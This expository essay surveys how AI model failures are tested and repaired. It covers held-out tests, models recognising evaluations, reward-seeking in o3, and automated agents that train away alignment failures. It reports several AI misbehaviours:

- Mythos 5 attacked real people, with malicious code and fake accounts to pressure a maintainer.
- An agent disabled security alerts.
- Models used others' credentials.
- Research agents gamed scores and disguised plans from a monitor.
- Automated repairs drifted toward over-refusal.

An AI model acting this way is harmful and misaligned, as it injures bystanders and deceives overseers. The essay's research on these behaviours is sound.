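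### Tests spoiled by reuse

Picking the repair with the best test score inflates that score, as with Xiaomi's recipes. If the heating company tried 20 versions of its classifier, all with a true accuracy of 92% and independent errors, the best would score about 93.6% on 1,000 messages by luck. Versions of one classifier share most of their errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it would grow with every further round.

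Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *The Reusable Holdout*. They generated data with 10,000 variables per example and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst looked for variables that seemed related to the label in both the training data and a held-out set, and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. The analyst used the held-out set only to check which variables looked reliable, but this was enough to raise the classifier's score on that set to about 63%.

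Their remedy puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. When the analyst asks for a score, the program compares the training result with the held-out result. If the two are close, it returns the training result. Otherwise it returns the held-out result with random noise added. Each reply reveals so little about the held-out data that the analyst can reuse it for many more questions, though not an unlimited number.

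### Tests spoiled by recognition

Even a new test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. An AISI investigation illustrates how hard the results can be to interpret.

In July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

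*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, replayed the incident by giving Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and letting it continue. The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model sometimes justified an attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, but it never wrongly concluded that the target was real.

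Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay and said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or only better at spotting tests. Suppose a model attacks in 2% of runs when it thinks it is being tested and in 20% when it doesn't. If it recognises 30% of runs as tests, its overall attack rate is 14.6%. If a later version recognises 90%, the rate falls to 3.8%, even though it still attacks in 20% of the runs it takes to be real.

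Researchers can report runs in which the model mentions being tested separately from those in which it doesn't, but this only partly solves the problem. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the two kinds of run may also differ in other ways.

Anthropic ran its own replay. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from a particular point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. This is strong evidence of a difference at that point but weaker evidence about the models in general, because the transcript came from a run in which Mythos 5 had gone wrong, and the other models may go wrong in other places.

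Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it is being tested or scored. Models that did this often respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's guess about the test's purpose helps explain the gap. In a hacking exercise, for example, a model might assume that it is supposed to break through every barrier. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though its failure rates didn't match those in real use.

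### Models that follow the grader

Some failures may stay hidden because the model has learned to do whatever is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves exactly like one that has learned to do what the developers want. The difference appears only when the grader's scores don't match what the developers want, or when there is no grader.

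In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain behavior and that users or developers prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, never how AI models behave, so the models could not just imitate behavior they had read about.

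The researchers need to describe both preferences. When they described only one party's wishes in early experiments, models sometimes inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a model that wrote code the way the grader liked might have been trying to please users.

The researchers measured the difference between the copies as

$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}R_1-\operatorname{logit}R_2,\qquad \operatorname{logit}R=\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$$

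where $R_1$ is how often the habit appears when the model believes the grader wants it, and $R_2$ is how often it appears when the model believes the grader wants the opposite. The logit keeps the measure from being squeezed when a habit is already very common or very rare. As a check, they trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

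They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking its promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: believed grader rewards completion | Broke promise: believed grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
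| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The later version was honest 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so it would have scored well on a test that made the reward clear. On questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotes, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 evaluations, though the trend varied among them.

These results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, and other models may differ. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. That was a course project on one model family, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

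If a model does follow its grader, a repair may teach it only that the grader penalises a certain action in certain circumstances. Developers usually respond to such a narrow repair by training on a wider range of cases. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not help, because a model that correctly predicts the grader earns a high reward in the new cases too.

### Traits that spread during training

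The remaining-rate formula treats every $p_i$ as fixed until a repair removes it. Reinforcement learning can change these rates, including those of behaviours that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it is

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

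Here $z$ is 1 if an answer has a certain trait and 0 if not, and $\bar z$ is the share of answers that have it. Training multiplies each answer's weight by a factor $w$, whose average is $\bar w$.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and that 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones sound certain. If training doubles the weight of right answers, the share of all answers that sound certain rises from 50% to 53.3%, even though the reward depends only on correctness. In the paper's simplest experiment, traits that did not affect the reward still became more common if they accompanied high reward and rarer if they accompanied low reward, but a trait that never appeared could not spread.

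A behaviour too rare to show up in a test can therefore become common later. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts this growth from how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much higher it scores than the alternatives. Each batch reinforces a behaviour in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its average advantage. At equal advantage, a behaviour in 0.1% of answers gets a hundredth of the reinforcement that a behaviour in 10% of answers gets, so it grows slowly at first and faster as it spreads. The developers found that some behaviours changed dramatically between the start and end of reinforcement learning.

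*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, training on a wider range of tasks favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

If a model trains for 1,000 steps in one environment, for example, a trick that works only there can be rewarded in all 1,000. If the same steps are spread evenly across 100 environments, each local trick can be rewarded in only ten, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be rewarded in all 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model in which reward-seeking could win even if it was very unlikely at the start, provided that training was varied enough.

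Trying to please the grader and trying to do what the user wants both work in many environments, so variety doesn't necessarily favour the wrong strategy. But variety can't separate the two if both earn the same reward. Developers who add varied examples to make a repair more general also need some cases where the two strategies lead to different actions, and a verifier that can tell which action is right.

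### Looking for what the tests miss

The simplest remedy is to test on fresh inputs. The developers of the 10,000-mode system would then see at once that their repairs had barely helped. The old inputs are still useful for catching regressions. OpenAI uses its fixed tests this way, tracking known problems from one model to the next.

New inputs should also be hard for models to recognise as a test. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, another language model simulates the software tools' replies, using a copy of the files and a record of the original session. Mistakes in these replies can still reveal that the situation is artificial. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated sessions that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real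 use, but later models may be able to tell the difference. In another report from April 2026, AISI could not rule out that models had behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

Developers can also hold back a detector, such as a monitor or a team of reviewers, and use it only to measure the result. It needs to look for different evidence from the detectors used in the repairs. In the example with 100 faults, suppose a held-back detector finds hard faults half the time. It would find about seven of the 15 that remain, whereas the usual tests found only two in their last round. A detector that tends to miss the same faults as those tests would find one or two and falsely reassure the developers. Once they start repairing the faults a held-back detector finds, it is no longer independent, and they need another one for the next measurement.

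Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, so OpenAI gives AI auditors a lot of compute to look for them. The auditors change the task after each attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. As with SURF, the number of failures they find isn't an estimate of how often users will encounter them.

Reports from real use can add to what the auditors find. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. As with Waymo's school bus violations, a count of such reports is hard to interpret unless developers also record how often people used the system. When a safeguard blocks an action, developers also can't see what the model would have done next.

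The heating company could estimate how many failures nobody reported by picking 500 messages at random each month from those its classifier marked "no action" and comparing them with later repair records. If two turned out to involve real faults, the estimated error rate among such messages would be 0.4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 1.4%. That estimate is imprecise, but it includes faults that customers never reported again, as long as an engineer eventually found them.

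## Applying one procedure to many tasks

So far the heating company has repaired one classifier. If it next wants to improve its appointment chatbot, and later a program that identifies boilers in photographs, reusing the procedure would be cheaper than designing a new one each time.

### What tasks can share and what each must supply

All three models go through the same loop of testing and retraining, with the same kinds of records of which data went into each version, what it scored, and which version to restore if the latest is worse. An AI agent can also take over the search by deciding what to try next, writing the code and interpreting the results.

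Each task needs its own test for recognising failures, source of right answers, way to make realistic inputs, and limits on side effects. For its classifier, the company has labelled messages, repair records, an archive of 200,000 messages and a rule against missing gas leaks, but none of these would help it judge photographs.

Several systems aim to work on more than one task. *DataEnvGym* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) presents a testbed in which a teacher agent sees a student model's errors, writes training data, retrains the student and repeats. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data and uses reinforcement learning to learn which data improve it. Pioneer Agent, the automated system that retrains small language models, can start from a log of a deployed model's failures. *Building a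 Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cloud platform for training and testing robots in simulation.

| | DataEnvGym | SEAL | Pioneer Agent | Robotics platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mathematics, programming, questions about images, tool use | Learning facts from a passage; grid puzzles | Classification, finding names in text, mathematics, summaries and others | Household, office and industrial robot tasks |
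| Failure test | Labelled questions for each task | Questions about each passage; a test grid for each puzzle | Verdicts from a scoring program, a judge model or a person | Success and failure conditions for each task |
| Right answers | The teacher agent writes them | An answer key for each passage or puzzle | Corrections from the judge or a person | Demonstrations, hand-written controllers or trained models |
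| Realistic inputs | The teacher agent writes them | The model rewrites the passage or transforms the puzzle | Logged inputs and generated variants | Simulated scenes, with checks that the robot can do the task |
| Limits on side effects | None among its standard parts | None in the reward | At most two regressions on a sample of inputs the old model got right | Planned collision measures and tests based on old failures |
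| Status | Tested | Tested | Tested | Mostly a proposal; one task runs |
| Main result | Average gains of 1.8 to 20.8 points on five tests | 33.5% to 47.0% on facts; 72.5% on puzzles, against 20% before reinforcement learning | 72.2% in a controlled test, against 71.2% with clean data only | None yet |

The robotics proposal shows how much work a new task can take. For a robot to practise pressing a button, somebody must specify the button's position, the direction of the press and the force or distance that counts as pressing it. Turning a knob requires a target angle and a tolerance. So far the platform can run one task in Isaac Sim, a commercial simulator, and record the robot's movements. Its failure analysis, targeted data and retraining are still at the planning stage.

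### What the tested systems gained

Khan and colleagues compared teachers that saw the student's errors with teachers that didn't. Seeing the errors added 3.5 percentage points when the teacher could write any data, but only 2.05 and 1.08 points in two versions that organised the work by skill. The total gains were often larger, including 15.2 points on one set of image questions and 20.8 on tool use. As in Alibaba's experiment with industrial questions, some of the improvement probably came from more data of the right kind, regardless of the student's errors.

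SEAL uses the same outer loop for both of its tasks, learning facts from a passage and solving puzzles. The model writes several versions of the training data, a separate copy trains on each version, and the model learns to imitate the versions that improved the copy's test result. For facts, the data it learned to write worked better than data from GPT-4.1, a larger model. But the researchers had to decide separately what the model could do in each task. It lists the implications of a passage, while for a puzzle it picks from a menu of rotations, flips and training settings. The puzzle result also comes from only eight test puzzles with five attempts each, and the researchers chose those puzzles because a small model could solve them with the right settings.

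*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, points out that a model could in principle use any program to change itself. In both papers, the model can choose only data and settings, and the method of updating the weights is fixed.

Pioneer Agent comes closest to the situation a company faces with a deployed model. It sorts failures into groups, sets aside those that training can't fix, and tests the remaining weaknesses on new inputs to confirm that each is real. It then trains the model on corrected failures, similar inputs with different answers, and some of the old training data.

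In the best-controlled experiment in *Pioneer Agent*, on school mathematics problems, every method had correct labels, even for problems with corrupted text. The agent's model scored one point higher than a model trained on clean problems, a difference of about six of the 572 test questions. This lead came entirely from clean questions. On noisy questions, the agent's model scored slightly lower, at 61.7% against 62.6%, which does not fit the paper's suggestion that exposure to harmless noise, such as typing errors, made the model more robust.

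The paper also reports an improvement from 84.9% to 99.3% in classifying customer requests, but the two figures cover different sets of requests. The old model classified 84.9% of all 2,999 logged requests correctly, and the new model fixed 99.3% of the old model's 453 failures. The training data included corrected versions of those failures, so memorisation could explain much of the result.

The agent's choice of remedies is better evidence that the procedure is general. One model marked far too many words as names, with 11,367 false alarms and 1,890 misses. The agent switched to a larger version, added passages without any names, and required much higher confidence before the model marked a word. For conversation summaries, a more precise prompt helped most. On trivia questions, the agent attributed 89% of a small model's failures to missing facts and stopped. Published costs ranged from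 $3.48 to $54.98 per run.

### Ten failures and one research loop

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, went further by letting agents choose the training method as well as the data. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The same system worked on ten unwanted behaviours, one at a time, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights:

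| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Size of larger model in retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% | 2× |
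| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

The "gap closed" is the improvement as a share of the distance between the original score and a perfect one, combined over several tests. A run worked as follows:

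1. Four agents surveyed earlier research on the failure.
2. Five research agents, all using Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitor checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from the research agent or any larger model.
4. The approved program trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
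5. A separate evaluator scored the model and posted the result for all five agents. They then tried again, for up to 48 hours or until scores stopped improving.

The researchers supplied a description of each failure, a model that showed it, and three to five benchmarks to improve. For each benchmark $b$, the evaluator calculated the share of the gap closed, $c_b$, and then took the geometric mean over all $B$ benchmarks:

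$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b},\qquad S=\left(\prod_{b=1}^{B}c_b\right)^{1/B}$$

If a method closes 80%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 43% but $S$ is 32%. If the third result falls to zero, the ordinary average is still 40%, but $S$ is zero. The agents therefore couldn't get a good score by improving results on one benchmark and neglecting another.

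They knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. Another benchmark was hidden from them entirely, in files only the evaluator could open.

The evaluator also disqualified methods that damaged general ability, but this check was weak. It used 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 tests of following instructions. A method failed only if the new model's 95% interval on one of these three sets lay entirely below the old model's. With samples this small, a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before the method was disqualified.

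Instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, ten falls out of ten would happen about once in a thousand times, so the decline is probably real. The method for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Because both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison such as McNemar's test would have detected smaller losses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

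### How far the repairs carried over

The top-scoring method for each failure beat the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks differed more from the original tests than others. For prompt injection, the original test used ordinary text, while the hidden one used an agent with tools. For power seeking, the hidden test used different games from the same collection of text adventures.

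For each failure, the researchers then chose one of the leading methods by its score on the hidden benchmark. Because that benchmark was now part of the selection, they ran an independent test with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the failure and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods lowered the rating for almost every failure and length of conversation.

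The methods also worked on larger models, several of them from a different developer. The researchers reran each training program on the larger model, so the results show that the procedure transfers, but not whether the repaired weights can be reused.

A higher benchmark score didn't always mean better behaviour in the audit. For deception, the original model had a Petri rating of 7.5. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered it to 5.4 and the winning method lowered it to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. Both ratings were still above the middle of the scale. A method near the bottom of the leaderboard raised the rating to 8.1. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. Mid-ranked methods therefore achieved most of the improvement, at least for the two failures the researchers examined this way.

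Whether a method carries over to other benchmarks seems to depend on having several tests to develop it on. When a team of agents had only one prompt-injection benchmark to improve on, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9%.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks had the same result. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark and trained 453 models in total. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. But when the researchers tried each team's winning method on the three tests that team had not worked on, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. For each method, one score rose and two fell. Hiding a benchmark's questions isn't enough protection,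 because a search can adapt to the benchmark's style without seeing them.

### Training method against training data

Many of the systems described so far keep the training method fixed and search only for better data. The researchers tested the cost of this restriction on sycophancy by limiting what the agents could change:

| What the agents could choose | Best gap closed |
|---|---|
| Any method and any permitted data | 26.4% |
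| Any permitted data, with imitation and self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Unaltered public data, with imitation only | 6.0% |
| Any permitted data, with imitation only | 4.5% |

Some agents could use only imitation, meaning supervised fine-tuning on given answers. Freedom to design the data didn't help them, even though they tried more methods than any other group. Adding self-distillation, where a model acts as its own teacher, raised the result from 4.5% to 18.7%.

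The unrestricted winner also altered the teacher's internal activity to push it away from sycophantic answers, then trained the student to match the teacher. It closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, but its combined score implies that it closed only about 8% on the third.

The experiment had one run per condition and covered one failure in a model with 2 billion weights. The researchers compared the methods only on the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve. "Any permitted data" also excluded answers from stronger models. Kutasov and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on text written with Claude's help and found that the content of the data made a very large difference. The sycophancy result therefore shows what a small model can gain from its own answers and public text, not that data matters little in general.

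The amount of data seems to matter less. The typical training set had between about 300 and 2,800 examples, depending on the failure. For seven of the ten failures, a method's score had almost no relationship to the size of its training set.

In the researchers' test on a much stronger model, the agent also relied on data alone, because it could not change the training method. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some training in good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best repaired model scored 65% for alignment in a Petri audit of ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Its repair data consisted of about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets.

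The comparison somewhat favours the agent, because it picked its best attempt using the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, while the released model's training had to serve many purposes that the audit doesn't measure. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The experiment provides little evidence about whether weak models can repair much stronger ones, since the two models had similar scores on an index of general capability (156 and 158).

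### Ten failures at once, and the pull towards refusal

A repair for one failure can make another worse, so the researchers also had agents work on ten kinds of harm together. These overlapped only partly with the original ten and included misinformation, self-harm and child safety. Twelve agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion weights, and another twelve on a model with 72 billion. A Petri audit of 548 conversations rated each attempt. If $k$ of the ten ratings improved, the score was

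$$S=\frac{k}{10}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{k}c_i\right)^{1/k}$$

where $c_i$ is the share of the gap closed on each improved rating. Closing 80% of the gap on one kind of harm and nothing on the others scores 8%, while closing 20% on all ten scores 20%.

The best accepted attempts scored 21.6% on the 32B model, where the average Petri rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92, and 38.7% on the 72B model, where it fell from 6.54 to 4.30. The ten goals rarely conflicted seriously. Of the 227 attempts on the 72B model, 141 improved every rating, and none made any rating significantly worse.

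Reducing harms conflicted with helpfulness. Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, contributed to 69 of 73 rejections for the smaller model and 84 of 90 for the larger one. One rejected attempt on the 32B model scored 48.0%, more than twice the winner's score, and beat the winner on nine of the ten harms, but it refused far more harmless requests than the original model.

The same thing happened in the jailbreak experiment. On one benchmark, the methods rejected for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum was 58%. Refusing more is an easy way to look safer, so an automated search finds it quickly. Without a limit on over-refusal, the procedure would have selected these models as its best.

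Even with the limit, the winners were borderline. The 72B winner passed the over-refusal check by 0.001 on a ten-point scale, so it might have failed a repeat of the audit.

### Comparison with human researchers

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a published paper on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method scored higher than the human ideas on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to reach that point. The researchers estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human participant.

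The comparison favored the agents, which could see their scores and try again, while the people proposed an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck has probably inflated it. The hidden benchmarks and Petri audits make it unlikely that luck explains all of the improvement over the original models, but they don't correct the comparison with people. A fairer test would give both sides the same number of attempts.

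A separate experiment compared 30 runs in which agents started from a person's idea with 30 runs without one. The results were similar, which suggests that the agents didn't need a person to suggest a starting point, although both groups had read a survey of human research.

Some agents tried to exploit the scoring, and the researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 records (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of these attempts became a final result. But the count covers only cheating that the monitor could recognise, and a more determined agent might hide it better.

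### Is better search enough?

One view is that a general procedure mainly requires automating the search for training methods. Agents given a new description and new benchmarks can already move from deception to privacy or hallucination, and find a different training method for each. On this view, agents will need less human design as they improve.

Evidence from ordinary skills partly supports this. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a target benchmark, internet access, ten hours on one processor and a model that has had only pre-training. The agent must find or make the data and write the training program itself. The same set-up covers seven benchmarks and four models. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports that a smaller agent model did poorly at this kind of work, so success seems to depend on the agent's ability.

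Recent agents still fall short of a developer's own training. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol raised a 4B model's average score from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the developer's version. The agent's models scored higher than the developer's at calling software functions (93.5% against 84.0%) but much lower on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests (13.6% against 49.2%). The comparison favors the agent, because each of its runs targeted a single benchmark, while the developer's figures come from one general model.

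The results only partly support the opposing view, that search was never the main obstacle and that a procedure stops being general wherever nobody can check success. The contrast between function calls and open-ended requests fits this view. But the agent also trailed the developer in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers, and came close to the developer on health questions, where answers are harder to judge.

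In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can list everything a household robot must avoid. A robot that cleans a kitchen shouldn't mix bleach with ammonia, and one that serves food shouldn't hand a whole blueberry to a one-year-old. A program can detect a collision from positions and forces, but recognising these hazards requires knowing what the objects are and what people will do with them. A simulator trained on recorded data may not help, because its predictions are poor for events unlike those in the data.

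Chen and colleagues accept a version of this objection. Their agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark or an audit. The ten failures were also favourable cases. The researchers accepted a benchmark only if the original model scored between 5% and 90% on it and an inspection of about 25 questions and 25 answers found it sound. Success on all ten therefore doesn't show how often the procedure would work on a randomly chosen failure.

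Failures that take a long time to appear would be hard to work on even with a good test. With thirty minutes of training per attempt, the five researchers could make about 150 attempts in a 48-hour run. If a failure appeared only after an agent had worked for two days, they would complete five attempts in that time, one each.

However, some uncheckable tasks can become checkable. A Petri audit needs a written description of the failure and a scale for the judge, which are much quicker to produce than a benchmark with hundreds of questions. AuditDM needs no description, only other models that disagree with the one it tests. Both still depend on a judge that can recognise the failure, and improving the search will not remove any kind of failure that the judge misses.

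The evidence favours the first view for failures that several different tests can detect. The agents found useful repairs for these at low cost, and the main remaining work was choosing the tests and setting the limits. When only one test is available, the jailbreak and prompt-injection experiments suggest that more search mostly just raises the score on that test. If there is no test, a person must first decide what counts as a failure.

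The heating company could probably hand its classifier to such an agent, because repair records eventually reveal many of the classifier's mistakes. But no record shows whether the chatbot was right to tell an elderly customer that the heating could wait until morning. Before handing over the chatbot, the company would have to decide, with people who know the risks, which answers are acceptable.
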